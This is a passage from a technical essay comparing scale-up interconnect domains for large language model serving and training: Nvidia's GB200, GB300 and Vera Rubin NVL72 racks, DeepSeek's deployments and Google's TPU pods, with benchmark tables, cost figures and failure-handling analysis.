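DeepSeek's decode units have shrunk since the first report. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a later layout for V3 and R1 that used 144 H800s in 18 servers, with two routed experts and the shared expert on each GPU. DeepSeek spreads decode for the newer V4.1-Flash over 64 to 128 GPUs, according to Park's *DeepInfer* (2026), a summary of DeepSeek's deployment notes on a Korean forum for AI developers. The upper end of that range still exceeds the capacity of a 72-GPU rack.

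Two eight-GPU servers can be enough to serve even the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports a setup that spread the model's experts over 16 H20s. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the H800, with full-speed NVLink but much less computing power. Each server produced 4,670 tokens per second, and each user received about 36 tokens per second, or one every 27.4 milliseconds on average. That speed is usable for a chatbot but slow for a model that reasons at length before it answers. Forecasters still dispute whether this approach would work well for models several times larger.

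The most detailed recent evidence on training comes from *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, by Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. They used eight-GPU servers with Nvidia's B300, a successor to the B200, for models ranging from 12.9 billion parameters on 16 GPUs to 1.2 trillion on 512. With the largest model, each GPU did 858 TFLOP/s of useful work, about a fifth of its 8-bit peak. DeepSeek's 432 TFLOP/s per GPU was a similar share of the H800's 8-bit peak.

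The institute's engineers rely less on traffic between servers than DeepSeek did. Their own method for exchanging tokens works within a server, where NVLink is fast, and they add pipeline parallelism when a model is too large. They can switch to DeepEP, a communication library that DeepSeek published, when experts are spread over several servers. They used it to run a model of 2.38 trillion parameters in a short capacity test. The test showed that a model that large fits and runs on eight-GPU domains, but a full training run would also have to stay fast and stable for weeks.

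Tao and colleagues also found that overlapping exchanges with arithmetic, as DeepSeek does, sometimes lost more time than it saved, because programs running at the same time compete for the GPU's resources and slow each other down. They tried handling experts in waves, alternating between two batches, and combining the whole expert layer into one program, but adopted none of these. One likely reason is that exchanges over NVLink inside a server are already short, so overlap can save less time than it does when tokens cross InfiniBand.

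## Seventy-two GPUs in one rack: GB200 NVL72 and its successors

While DeepSeek was working around the eight-GPU limit in software, Nvidia was developing hardware that raised it. In March 2024 the company announced the GB200 NVL72, a rack whose 72 Blackwell GPUs form one NVLink domain. Nvidia also sells almost the same GPU in eight-GPU servers, as the B200, so comparing the two shows fairly directly how much a larger domain helps.

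### How the rack is built

The rack holds 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two Grace processors, and nine switch trays with two switch chips each. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) describes the wiring of its successor, the GB300 NVL72, which has the same layout. Each GPU has 18 NVLink ports, one for each of the 18 switch chips.

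The switch chips limit the rack to 72 GPUs. Devraj and colleagues give each chip's capacity as 3.6 TB/s in each direction. One link carries 50 GB/s each way, so a chip has room for 72 links. Every GPU needs a link to every chip, so 72 GPUs use all the ports and leave none for another GPU or a cable to another rack. Each GPU's 18 links add up to 900 GB/s each way, the full NVLink bandwidth of a Blackwell GPU.

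All 1,296 links are passive copper. At 200 gigabits per second per pair of wires, each link needs two pairs in each direction, so the rack contains 5,184 pairs. Copper reaches only about a meter at that speed, so the switch trays are in the middle of the rack, between the compute trays, as shown in the diagram in SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* (2026). A tray is about 4.4 cm high, so all 27 trays occupy 1.2 meters, and the longest vertical distance from a GPU to a switch is less than a meter.

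Patel and colleagues estimate that the GB200 rack draws about 120 kW, three times the usual capacity of an air-cooled H100 rack, so it uses liquid cooling. Nvidia specifies a water supply temperature of 45 °C, which is warm enough for a data center to cool the water with outside air. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) explain in *Vera Rubin* that many data centers were not ready for more than 100 kW in one rack, so Nvidia offered them a less dense version that split the 72 GPUs between two racks.

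### From Blackwell to Vera Rubin

Nvidia has kept the domain at 72 GPUs for two further generations and improved almost everything else.

| | GB200 NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM per GPU | 192 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM per rack | 13.8 TB | 20.7 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Memory bandwidth per GPU | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
| NVLink per GPU, each way | 0.9 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
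| Switch chips | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Scale-out network per GPU, each way | 0.05 TB/s | 0.1 TB/s | 0.2 TB/s |
| 4-bit arithmetic per GPU (trillion operations/s) | 10,000 | 15,000 | 35,000 |
| Rack power | about 120 kW | up to about 150 kW | about 180–216 kW |

The last two power figures are estimates. SemiAnalysis' efficiency data for the GB300 imply 2.1 kW per GPU, or 153 kW for 72, which probably includes some equipment outside the rack. For Vera Rubin, Chu and colleagues report an efficient setting of 1,800 W per GPU and a fast setting of 2,300 W, which raises the power of the whole rack by 20%. The extra 500 W per GPU adds up to 36 kW over 72 GPUs. Since that is the 20% increase, the rack must draw about 180 kW at the efficient setting and 216 kW at the fast one.

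Nvidia doubled the bandwidth from Blackwell to Vera Rubin by using twice as many switch chips, each with no more capacity than before. Each GPU now has 36 links instead of 18. Each switch chip still serves 72 GPUs, so the domain did not grow. For most of 2025 Nvidia called the rack NVL144, counting the two large compute dies in each GPU package separately, but it went back to counting packages that December.

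GPU arithmetic speed has grown faster than NVLink bandwidth. By DeepSeek's rule for V4, a B200 needs about 0.73 TB/s to hide expert exchanges behind 8-bit arithmetic at full speed, and NVLink supplies 0.9 TB/s. Chu and colleagues estimate that Rubin does 8-bit arithmetic about 3.5 times as fast, so it would need about 2.6 TB/s, but NVLink supplies 1.8 TB/s. Rubin may therefore have too little bandwidth, although GPUs seldom run near their peak speed, which lowers the requirement.

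Nvidia scheduled Vera Rubin for the second half of 2026. Chu and colleagues expected the first units to read memory at about 20 TB/s instead of 22, because memory makers were struggling to reach the speed Nvidia had asked for. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still treats the GB300 NVL72 as the most widely available rack-scale system. All the independent measurements below come from Blackwell.

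### The same GPU in a server and in a rack

The 4.4x advantage that SemiAnalysis reported for the rack is the highest point on a curve. In its InferenceX benchmark on May 22, 2026, SemiAnalysis ran DeepSeek-R1 on both systems with 4-bit weights, prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each, and separate GPUs for prefill and decode. The table gives tokens per second per GPU, including prompt tokens.

| Speed for each user | GB200 NVL72 | B200 servers | Ratio |
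|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens/s | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 |
| 75 tokens/s | 9,379 | 6,968 | 1.35 |
| 100 tokens/s | 6,781 | 3,047 | 2.23 |
| 125 tokens/s | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39 |
| 150 tokens/s | 1,922 | 583 | 3.30 |
| 200 tokens/s | 432 | 332 | 1.30 |
| 250 tokens/s | 186 | 193 | 0.97 |

At low speeds, large batches let both systems overlap communication between GPUs with computation. At medium speeds, the rack benefits from spreading the experts over 32 GPUs. SemiAnalysis argues that B200 servers can't get the same benefit because the scale-out network is too slow for the communication to be fully overlapped.

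Above 200 tokens per second, the benchmark used groups of eight GPUs for the experts on both systems, and the two performed about equally. Since the rack loses its lead when it does not use the larger domain, the lead can't come from some other difference between the machines.

The exact height of the peak is uncertain because SemiAnalysis lists measurements of the rack at 91 and 164 tokens per second but none between them. The value at 125 appears to be an interpolation. At the two measured speeds, the rack was about 1.8 and 2.3 times as good.

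Other InferenceX results for DeepSeek-R1 help to separate the effect of the domain from that of the chip, because they include the newer B300 GPU. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B300 vs GB200 NVL72* sets a newer chip in a small domain against an older chip in a large one, and SemiAnalysis also compares the two racks with each other. In tokens per second per GPU:

| System | At 93 tokens/s per user | At 162 tokens/s per user |
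|---|---|---|
| B300, domain of 8 | 8,128 | 1,801 |
| GB200, domain of 72 | 11,532 | 4,192 |
| GB300, domain of 72 | 12,534 | 5,394 |

At the lower speed, the older GPU in the larger domain produces 42% more output than the newer GPU in a server. At the higher speed, it produces 2.3 times as much. Replacing the older GPU with the newer one in a domain of the same size adds 9% at the lower speed and 29% at the higher one. Moving the newer GPU from a server to a rack adds 54% at the lower speed and triples output at the higher one. For this model, the larger domain increased output much more than the better chip did.

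The pattern also holds at 8-bit precision with prompts of 8,000 tokens. SemiAnalysis found that a GB300 rack produced 1.9 times as many tokens per GPU as a B300 server at 73 tokens per second per user, and 3.7 times as many at 126. At 178, the server produced 32% more tokens per GPU than the rack. At 126, the rack handled about 253 requests at a time and the server about eight, so an operator needs plenty of traffic to get the benefit. These ratios are less reliable than the first set because SemiAnalysis warns that some of its figures count only the prefill or only the decode GPUs.

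With a larger model, the chip can matter more. On the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports up to 2.83 times as much output from the GB300 rack as from the GB200 rack, with the same number of GPUs in the domain. The most likely reason is memory. Zhu and colleagues found that V4-Pro takes up 217 GB per GPU when split across the four GPUs of one compute tray. That leaves 71 GB free for KV caches on a GB300, but a GB200 has only 192 GB, so the model must be split across more than four GPUs.

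### Nvidia's "30 times"

When Nvidia announced the GB200 NVL72, it claimed up to 30 times the inference performance of the same number of H100s. Nvidia's example was a mixture-of-experts model with 1.8 trillion parameters generating 20 tokens per second for each user. The two systems differed in chip, number format and domain size.

The rack used 4-bit numbers, which the H100 can't calculate with. A Blackwell GPU does about five times as many operations per second at 4 bits as an H100 does at 8. It also reads memory 2.4 times as fast, and each weight takes up half as many bytes, so it reads weights 4.8 times as fast. The chip and the format together therefore account for a factor of about five, whether arithmetic or memory limits speed. The remaining factor of six is due to the larger domain and any difference in software.

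The larger domain gave less than a sixfold gain in every test with DeepSeek-R1, and only a 15% gain at 25 tokens per second, close to the speed in Nvidia's example. But R1 fits in one B200 server. The model in Nvidia's example takes up 1.8 TB at 8 bits, which would nearly fill the memory of three H100 servers, so its traffic had to cross InfiniBand. Nvidia had chosen the kind of model that benefits most from a larger domain, one too big for the old domain that fitted easily in the new one. Nvidia also made its claim before DeepSeek showed how well H100-class servers could run such a model. When LMSYS later spread R1's experts over 96 H100s, the GB200 rack outperformed them by a factor of 4.8 per GPU.

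Later claims are larger. *NVIDIA touts GB300 to slash AI agent inference costs* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a claim of up to 50 times the throughput per megawatt of the H100's generation. A summary of InferenceX results on SemiWiki, a chip-industry forum, gives up to about 100 times the throughput of H100s, even though the H100s spread their experts over many servers.

Such ratios can be correct and still be a poor guide to typical use. Each system has a top speed per user, and its output per GPU falls toward zero as it approaches that speed. A comparison just below the older system's limit can therefore produce almost any ratio. The reverse can also happen. At 300 tokens per second, the GB200 rack in SemiAnalysis' test could not run at all, while the B200 servers still produced 67 tokens per second per GPU.

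In April 2025 Nvidia reported a different "30 times" result, from the industry benchmark MLPerf: the GB200 NVL72 had 30 times the throughput of an eight-GPU H200 server on the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. This time Nvidia compared whole systems. Most of the difference came from having nine times as many GPUs, and each GPU was a little more than three times as fast.

### What the larger domain costs

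SemiAnalysis estimated in May 2026 that a GPU costs $2.21 per hour in a GB200 rack, 13% more than the $1.95 it costs in a B200 server. At 25 tokens per second per user, the higher price cancels nearly all of the rack's advantage, and a million tokens cost only 1% less on the rack than on the servers. At 125 tokens per second per user, they cost about a quarter as much on the rack as on the servers. At 225 tokens per second per user and above, the servers are cheaper.

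The premium nearly disappears in the next generation. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, which uses prices from July 2026, puts the B300 at $2.26 per hour and the GB300 in a rack at $2.31. At these prices, the rack gives 53% more output per dollar at 95 tokens per second and 170% more at 167, but the server is 3% cheaper per token at 240. Operators therefore have a strong reason to buy racks if they sell reasoning models at 100 to 170 tokens per second, but little reason if they sell slow, cheap tokens.

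These prices leave out the difficulty of getting the racks to work. Cables inside the compute trays were the main point of failure in assembling GB200 and GB300 racks, according to Chu and colleagues. Nvidia removed the cables from the Vera Rubin tray and says this cuts assembly time from more than an hour and a half to about five minutes.

### Waiting and sharing

The synchronization study by Devraj and colleagues (August 2026) raises the question of whether 72 is too many. Their simulation takes a fixed amount of switch capacity and asks how many GPUs should share it. Communication time in each training step is

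n × Q ÷ C + R ÷ (n × B) + wait(n)

where n is the number of GPUs in the domain, Q is the data each GPU sends inside it and C is the total switch capacity. R is the data the domain sends over the scale-out network, and B is each GPU's bandwidth on that network. Adding GPUs raises the first term, because each GPU gets a smaller share of the switches. It lowers the second, because more network cards share the outside traffic. The third, the wait for the slowest GPU, also rises with n, and standard simulators leave it out.

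In a simulation of Llama 3 70B with tensor parallelism over eight GPUs, the best domain size at a total bandwidth of 130 TB/s is 24 GPUs, or 32 if waiting is ignored. A Vera Rubin rack has the same total bandwidth, shared by 72 GPUs. At four times that bandwidth, the best size rises to 48 GPUs, or 64 if waiting is ignored. The simulation also predicts that a 72-GPU domain needs 3.3 times as much bandwidth as standard simulators suggest to keep communication below 12% of step time.

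These numbers are weak evidence against large domains in general. The model is dense and small enough to train in groups of eight, so it gains little from a bigger pool, and communication time changes only slowly around the optimum. The result would be different for a mixture of experts that needs 64 GPUs just to hold its weights. The wait is a stronger objection, because when Devraj and colleagues fixed every GPU at the same clock speed, the wait shrank but did not disappear, and training slowed by up to 14%.

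Raffi and colleagues tested on a real GB300 rack whether training jobs running at the same time slow one another down. Nearly all slowdowns were below 1.5%, and the rare exceptions reached 4%. A cloud provider can therefore divide a rack among customers with little loss of speed, at least as far as NVLink is concerned. On the European supercomputer JUPITER, by contrast, an eight-GPU job spread over distant parts of the network sometimes ran more than 20 times slower when other jobs were active.

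A single job did not always scale perfectly, even with the rack to itself. A small vision model using plain data parallelism fell to 80–85% efficiency on 32 to 64 GPUs, because the all-reduce across all the GPUs took too long to overlap fully with computation. Methods that exchange data within smaller groups of GPUs kept their efficiency.

Raffi and colleagues replaced the arithmetic with timed pauses based on each GPU's peak speed. Real arithmetic takes longer, so the test exaggerates the share of time spent on communication. The pauses are also nearly identical on every GPU, which removes the variation that Devraj and colleagues blame for most of the waiting. The two studies are therefore compatible, because the switches in a 72-GPU domain can handle heavy traffic well even when the GPUs start communicating at different times.

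Zhu and colleagues measured how much of the advertised bandwidth software can use. One GB300 copied data to another at about 825 GB/s, or 92% of the specified 900 GB/s, but only with blocks larger than 2 GB. A 1 MB block moved at 47 GB/s. Programs that exchange tokens between experts use a different method, so these figures do not apply to them directly. They still show why dividing a small message's size by 900 GB/s greatly underestimates the transfer time.

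### When one GPU fails

A GPU failure can also waste more hardware in a larger domain. With tensor parallelism, one failed GPU stops its whole group. Suppose a random 0.1% of GPUs are down at any moment. Then about 0.8% of eight-GPU domains and 7% of 72-GPU domains contain at least one failed GPU. If one failure idles the whole domain, the larger size wastes almost nine times as much hardware.

Arfeen, Mudigere and colleagues, from Nvidia and Carnegie Mellon University, address this problem in *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025). They estimate that when 0.1% of GPUs have failed, a job that uses tensor parallelism over very large groups can lose nearly 10% of its training throughput. In their method, the surviving GPUs in an impaired group split the matrices into wider strips, and the group's workload is reduced in proportion to the GPUs it has lost. Its strips no longer match those of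 the healthy groups, so the software has to rearrange the gradients before the groups can combine them.

An impaired group that does less work still reduces throughput somewhat. The paper therefore also proposes racks with spare power and cooling, so that the surviving GPUs can run faster and keep up with the other groups. That would bring the loss close to zero, but the operator would have to pay for electrical capacity that sits unused most of the time. Using smaller groups inside the rack is simpler and limits the damage from each failure, but it gives up some of the benefit of a large domain.

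A switch failure does less harm, because every GPU has links to all the other switches. Nvidia says a Vera Rubin rack can route traffic around a missing switch tray while jobs continue. Each of the nine trays holds a ninth of the switch chips, so losing one would reduce each GPU's NVLink bandwidth by about 11%. Nvidia also says operators can replace trays without emptying the rack, although a compute tray, with its four GPUs, has to go offline for service.

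After a failure in serving, the operator has to load the model onto replacement GPUs. Copying V4-Pro's 217 GB per GPU from a working copy takes about 0.3 seconds over NVLink. But Zhu and colleagues measured that Nvidia's standard communication library takes 10 to 110 seconds to set up connections before the transfer can start. Their software lets one GPU address another's memory directly after about 10 milliseconds of preparation. It cut the time to load several copies of the model across a rack from 87 seconds to 0.32 seconds.

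### Keeping expert groups inside a rack

A cluster of NVL72 racks has fast links only within each rack, so software has to account for rack boundaries. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes this problem in the training of a model with 550 billion parameters and 512 experts per layer. During reinforcement learning on GB200 racks, the GPUs that shared a set of experts were sometimes in different racks, and their exchanges then went over InfiniBand at a small fraction of NVLink's speed. This slowed the job without causing a crash or an error message.

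This happened because Ray, the open-source system that started the worker processes, gave each machine a random identifier unrelated to its location. Megatron, Nvidia's training software, then formed expert groups from the workers in whatever order it received them. This matters less with eight-GPU servers, since the GPUs of one server appear together in the list. But an NVL72 domain consists of 18 machines, and Ray's list did not show which machines shared a rack.

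The engineers fixed this by making placement follow the NVLink domains. When a machine starts, a small script reads an identifier shared by all GPUs in one domain and reports it to Ray. The software then sorts the workers by domain and by physical position within it, and numbers them in that order. It can also leave out GPUs in domains too incomplete to supply a full group. Throughput rose by 20% on the same hardware. That gain exceeds the rack's entire advantage over eight-GPU servers at 25 tokens per second in SemiAnalysis' test, so careless placement can easily waste the performance a buyer paid for.

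Jobs on a 72-GPU rack often leave some GPUs out, because expert counts and group sizes are usually powers of two and the largest that fits is 64. Groups of 16, 32 or 64 all leave eight GPUs over, which can do other work or be kept as spares. Groups of eight fill the rack exactly but make little use of its size.

Placement can't keep all of a group's traffic inside the domain when the group is larger than the domain. To train Nemotron 3 Ultra to handle texts of a million tokens, Nvidia spread the experts over 128 GPUs, so at least part of the exchange between them had to leave the rack.

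## Google's TPU pods: thousands of chips in one domain

Google was already building domains of hundreds of chips when Nvidia's had eight or sixteen. Google calls the largest set of TPUs joined by its own chip-to-chip links a pod. The most detailed public account is *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023), which Google's engineers published three years after the fourth-generation chip went into service. The paper lists 256 chips in a TPU v2 pod, 1,024 in a v3 pod and 4,096 in a v4 pod. The newest training pod, built from the TPU 8t, has 9,600.

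| Pod | Year | Chips | HBM | Peak exaflops | Number format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 256 | about 4 TB | 0.012 | 16-bit |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 1,024 | 35 TB | 0.13 | 16-bit |
| TPU v4 | 2020 | 4,096 | 141 TB | 1.1 | 16-bit |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 8,960 | 860 TB | 4.1 | 16-bit |
| Ironwood (TPU v7) | 2025 | 9,216 | 1,770 TB | 42.5 | 8-bit |
| TPU 8t | announced 2026 | 9,600 | 2,070 TB | 121 | 4-bit |

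An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. Most of the pod totals are one chip's specification multiplied by the number of chips. *TPUv7*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), puts an Ironwood chip's memory level with that of a GB200 GPU, which has 192 GB.

The changes of number format exaggerate the gains in the last rows. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat claims nearly three times the compute per pod for TPU 8t compared with Ironwood, which matches the ratio of 121 to 42.5 exaflops, or 2.8. But this compares 4-bit operations with 8-bit ones, because Ironwood has no 4-bit arithmetic. TPU 8t runs half as fast at 8 bits as at 4, so its pod reaches about 60 exaflops at 8 bits, or 1.4 times Ironwood's total. The number of chips per pod has risen only 7% since v5p, while memory per pod has grown 2.4 times.

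Google counts each Ironwood package as one chip. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) explain in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* that each package holds two compute dies, which software treats as separate devices. A pod of 9,216 chips therefore contains 18,432 compute dies.

### Cubes joined by mirrors

The v2 and v3 pods were flat grids. At v3's size, some links joining opposite edges were already too long for copper, and an optical link cost more than ten times as much as a copper one. Google wanted the next pod to have four times as many chips as v3. Jouppi and colleagues worried that a flat grid of that size would need too many optical links, have too little bandwidth between its halves, and nearly always contain a broken part.

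Google built TPU v4 from cubes of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 chips. Each cube fills one rack, along with 16 host computers that each serve four chips. Copper links connect the chips inside the cube. Each of the six faces has 16 outward optical links, one per chip, so 96 optical links leave the rack.

These links run to optical circuit switches, boxes of tiny mirrors that reflect the light from one fiber into another. The mirrors take milliseconds to turn and then stay in position, typically for a whole job. Unlike an InfiniBand switch or an NVSwitch, which reads each packet of data and routes it to its destination, an optical circuit switch reflects the light without reading the data. It therefore uses very little power and works at any speed the fiber can carry, but it connects each input to only one output at a time. Google also sends light both ways through each fiber, which halves the number of fibers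 and ports.

The number of ports on a switch sets the size of the pod. A row of chips can close into a ring only if the fibers from opposite faces of a cube reach the same switch, so each cube uses two ports on each of 48 switches. A v4 switch has 128 working ports, enough for 64 cubes of 64 chips each, or 4,096 chips. Patel and colleagues describe the same scheme for Ironwood with 288 ports per switch, which allows 144 cubes, or 9,216 chips.

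By the same arithmetic, TPU 8t's 9,600 chips would make 150 cubes and need 300 ports per switch. But ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports 300 racks per pod, so each rack now holds only 32 chips, or half a cube.

### Slices and broken hosts

Most jobs run on a slice of the pod, a smaller torus that Google's software assembles by turning the mirrors. On v3, a job that needed 256 chips had to wait until 256 neighboring chips were free. On v4, the scheduler can join any four free cubes in the building.

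Jouppi and colleagues sampled the slices that Google's v4 users used on one day in November 2022. About 43% had 64 chips or fewer, and only 8% had 2,048 or more. Multiplying each share by the slice size suggests that the largest 8% held more than half of the chips in use. No slice size above 3,072 chips was common enough to be listed.

Training stops if any part of a slice fails, and on v4 the main problem was the host computers. A slice of 1,024 chips needs 256 hosts. If each host works 99% of the time, all 256 are up at once only about 8% of the time (0.99 to the power of 256). If Google had wired the pod permanently into four quarters, each quarter would also be usable only about 8% of the time.

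With the optical switches, the software only has to find enough healthy cubes. The 16 hosts of a cube are all up at the same time 85% of the time, so about 54 of the 64 cubes are usable at any moment. A 1,024-chip slice takes 16 cubes, so 54 cubes are enough for three slices, which use 75% of the pod. This matches the figure in the paper. Without the optical switches, the hosts would have to be available 99.9% of the time to give reasonable results.

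The mirrors can't help a job that needs all 4,096 chips, because there are no spare cubes. Even if each host is available 99.9% of the time, all 1,024 are up together only 36% of the time. Google's users therefore limited their jobs to 3,072 chips and kept a quarter of the pod in reserve. On Ironwood, too, the usual job is smaller than the pod. Patel and colleagues reported in November 2025 that Google supported slices of up to 2,048 chips, and they expect jobs on all 9,216 to be rare.

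Vahdat sets a target of more than 97% productive time for TPU 8t, but Google has not published a measured figure. Vahdat also says the pod can route around a faulty link without interrupting the job. When a chip fails, according to ServeTheHome, the system drops it, brings in a spare and restarts from the last saved state.

The mirrors also let Google start using a pod one rack at a time. A v3 pod could not be used until technicians had installed and tested all 1,024 chips and every cable, so one late part delayed the whole pod.

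### Why a torus is cheap, and what it gives up

A torus is cheap to extend because each chip has its own six links, and few of them need optics. The eight chips in the middle of a cube need no optical transceivers, a chip on a corner needs three, and the average is 1.5 per chip. Nvidia's abandoned DGX GH200 had nine optical cables and one switch chip per GPU. In v4, the mirrors, fibers and transceivers together accounted for less than 5% of the system's cost and less than 3% of its power. Jouppi and colleagues estimate that Google would have needed 568 InfiniBand switches in place of the 48 optical ones.

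Each Ironwood link uses an 800-gigabit transceiver, so a chip can send 100 GB/s over each of its six links, or 600 GB/s in all. Nvidia's B200 can send 900 GB/s. TPU 8t and 8i double Ironwood's total to 1,200 GB/s, compared with 1,800 GB/s for Nvidia's Rubin.

An all-to-all exchange can use only part of that bandwidth. In the formula given earlier, v × longest side ÷ (4 × W), W is 200 GB/s for Ironwood, counting both directions around a ring. That gives these upper limits on how fast each chip can send:

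| Shape | Chips | All-to-all speed per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 × 4 | 64 | 200 GB/s |
| 8 × 8 × 8 | 512 | 100 GB/s |
| 16 × 16 × 16 | 4,096 | 50 GB/s |
| 16 × 24 × 24 | 9,216 | 33 GB/s |

In an NVL72 rack the limit is 900 GB/s, so a slice of 64 Ironwood chips has less than a quarter of the rack's bandwidth for expert exchange. Across the full pod, the limit is below the 50 to 100 GB/s of the network card in a B200 server. An operator who wants to spread experts widely would therefore use a small, compact slice and run other copies of the model or other jobs on the remaining thousands of chips.

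Google has reduced this weakness mainly by moving from a flat grid to three dimensions. Cutting a 64 × 64 torus in half severs 128 links, while cutting a 16 × 16 × 16 torus in half severs 512. Jouppi and colleagues put v4's bandwidth across the middle at two to four times v3's for the same number of chips. This made the table lookups in recommendation models, which rely on all-to-all exchanges, 1.1 to 2 times as fast.

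The other remedy, twisting, applies to slices that are longer in some directions than in others. Google can shift the links that close the rings so that they connect to a different row, which shortens the longest routes. Twisting raised measured all-to-all throughput by 63% on a 4 × 4 × 8 slice and by 31% on a 4 × 8 × 8 slice. It requires only a new mirror setting and new routing tables, and users chose it for 86% of the slices whose shape allowed it.

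Users also have to match the shape of the slice to the way they split the model. In one case, a newcomer trained a language model on 512 chips arranged as 4 × 8 × 16, with each matrix split 16 ways in one direction and 32 in the other. An automated search found that an 8 × 8 × 8 arrangement with a 64-by-8 split made training 2.3 times as fast. For GPT-3, the search beat an expert's configuration by 20%. When switches connect all the chips, users still have to choose the split but not the shape.

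Jouppi and colleagues also simulated v4 built the way Nvidia's customers built clusters, with groups of eight chips joined by InfiniBand at half the link speed. An all-reduce took 1.8 to 2.4 times as long, and an all-to-all 1.2 to 2.4 times. But communication is only part of a training step, and they concede the whole job might slow down by as little as 10%. They consider availability, cost and ease of deployment more important than speed. The estimate predates the large mixture-of-experts models that now dominate, which exchange much more data, so the slowdown would probably be greater today.

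### Boardfly: fewer hops and a smaller pod

Long routes slow decode more than training, so Google gave up the torus for TPU 8i, its new inference chip. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, compare the two layouts for 1,024 chips. In a torus of 8 × 8 × 16, data never has to go more than halfway around a ring, so the farthest chip is

8/2 + 8/2 + 16/2 = 16 hops

away. In the new layout, called Boardfly, no chip is more than seven hops from any other.

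Boardfly has three tiers. Four chips on a board form a ring, with 16 links leading off the board. Eight boards form a group of 32 chips, and copper cables connect every board to every other, using 11 of each board's 16 links. Optical circuit switches connect each of 36 groups directly to all the others. The five remaining links on each board give each group 40 optical links, of which it needs 35 to reach the other groups.

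A message to another group thus crosses one optical link. It also makes up to three hops within the group where it starts and up to three within the group where it ends. Three hops could be, for example, one along the board, one to a second board and one along that board.

In an all-to-all exchange, the direct links also give each chip more bandwidth than a torus would. Each link carries 200 GB/s each way, so 35 links shared by 32 chips allow about 220 GB/s per chip. A 1,024-chip torus with equally fast links would allow 100 GB/s per chip.

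Gupta and Mugazambi claim up to 50% lower latency for work that communicates heavily. The drop from 16 hops to seven is for the worst case. An average trip through that torus takes eight hops, so a typical message saves much less. TPU 8i also has a unit for adding up partial results. According to ServeTheHome, it sits beside the network links, so data no longer has to travel to the compute dies and back. Google says the unit cuts the on-chip delay of these operations to as little as a fifth.

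The drawback of this layout is a smaller pod. Each group has 40 optical links and can connect directly to at most 40 others, so the pod is limited to 41 groups, or 1,312 chips. Google would need more links per chip, or longer routes, to build a larger one.

Google gives two sizes for the pod. Its 36 groups of 32 chips make 1,152, but Gupta and Mugazambi also write of "up to 1,024 active chips", which is 32 groups. They don't explain the difference, but the four extra groups are probably spares, which would let the pod still offer 1,024 chips, a convenient power of two, when some chips fail. Users of an NVL72 rack often do much the same when they run a job on 64 of its 72 GPUs, which also leaves one ninth spare.

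The 1,152 chips together have 332 TB of HBM, 16 times as much as a GB300 NVL72 rack. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026) gives the pod's compute as 11.6 exaflops at 8 bits. That matches 1,152 times the chip's 4-bit peak of 10.1 petaflops, so the figure most likely refers to 4-bit arithmetic.

As of mid-November 2026, customers could not yet rent either new chip. Vahdat had promised in April that both would be available later in the year, but Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, still listed them as "Coming soon" that month, as did Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*. The newest TPU on offer was Ironwood, whose general release Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2025) had announced a year earlier in *Announcing Ironwood TPUs General Availability and new Axion VMs*. Google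 may already use the new chips for its own models, since it has often run TPUs internally before selling access to them.

Google announced two more versions on November 9. TPU 8tx uses the 8t's silicon in a Boardfly network, and TPU 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package. If Google counts the 8i Max by the package, as it does with Ironwood, a pod's computing power could double without changing its advertised size.

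### Training on more than one pod

Google's largest training runs have needed more than one pod for years. In 2022 the company trained PaLM, a dense model with 540 billion parameters, on 6,144 TPU v4 chips split evenly between two pods. Each pod held a complete copy of the model and processed half of every batch. The pods then exchanged gradients over the ordinary data-center network.

The large domain let Google split PaLM within each pod without a pipeline. Google cut the matrices 12 ways for tensor parallelism and spread the weights and training examples over 256 such groups. Megatron-Turing NLG, a model of almost the same size, needed a pipeline of 35 eight-GPU servers for each copy. Jouppi and colleagues report that PaLM's chips ran at 57.8% of their peak for 50 days. That figure includes calculations that the chips repeated to save memory. The PaLM paper reports about 46% without them.

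Ibarra and colleagues argue that newer models benefit in the same way. On a v5p pod, an operator could split the training of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 by matrices, experts and training examples alone, whereas DeepSeek also needed 16 pipeline stages.

Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes data-parallel training across several v5p pods of 8,960 chips each, in more than one data center. The slower network between pods is good enough for exchanging gradients.

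Earlier TPUs shared Google's general data-center network, but TPU 8t has a dedicated one called Virgo. It has two layers of switches and can connect 134,000 chips, or about 14 pods. Gupta and Mugazambi give its total bandwidth as 47 petabits per second, with up to four times as much per chip as before. Divided evenly, that is about 44 GB/s per chip. The links inside a pod are about 27 times faster, so it still matters a great deal for tensor and expert parallelism whether chips are in the same pod.

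Google says its software can extend a training run beyond Virgo by combining more than a million TPUs in different clusters, which would take over 100 pods, but it has not reported such a run. Pod size therefore doesn't limit how many chips can train one model, but it does determine how large each closely connected copy of the model can be and how much of the work has to rely on data parallelism.

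### Ironwood against Nvidia's GPUs

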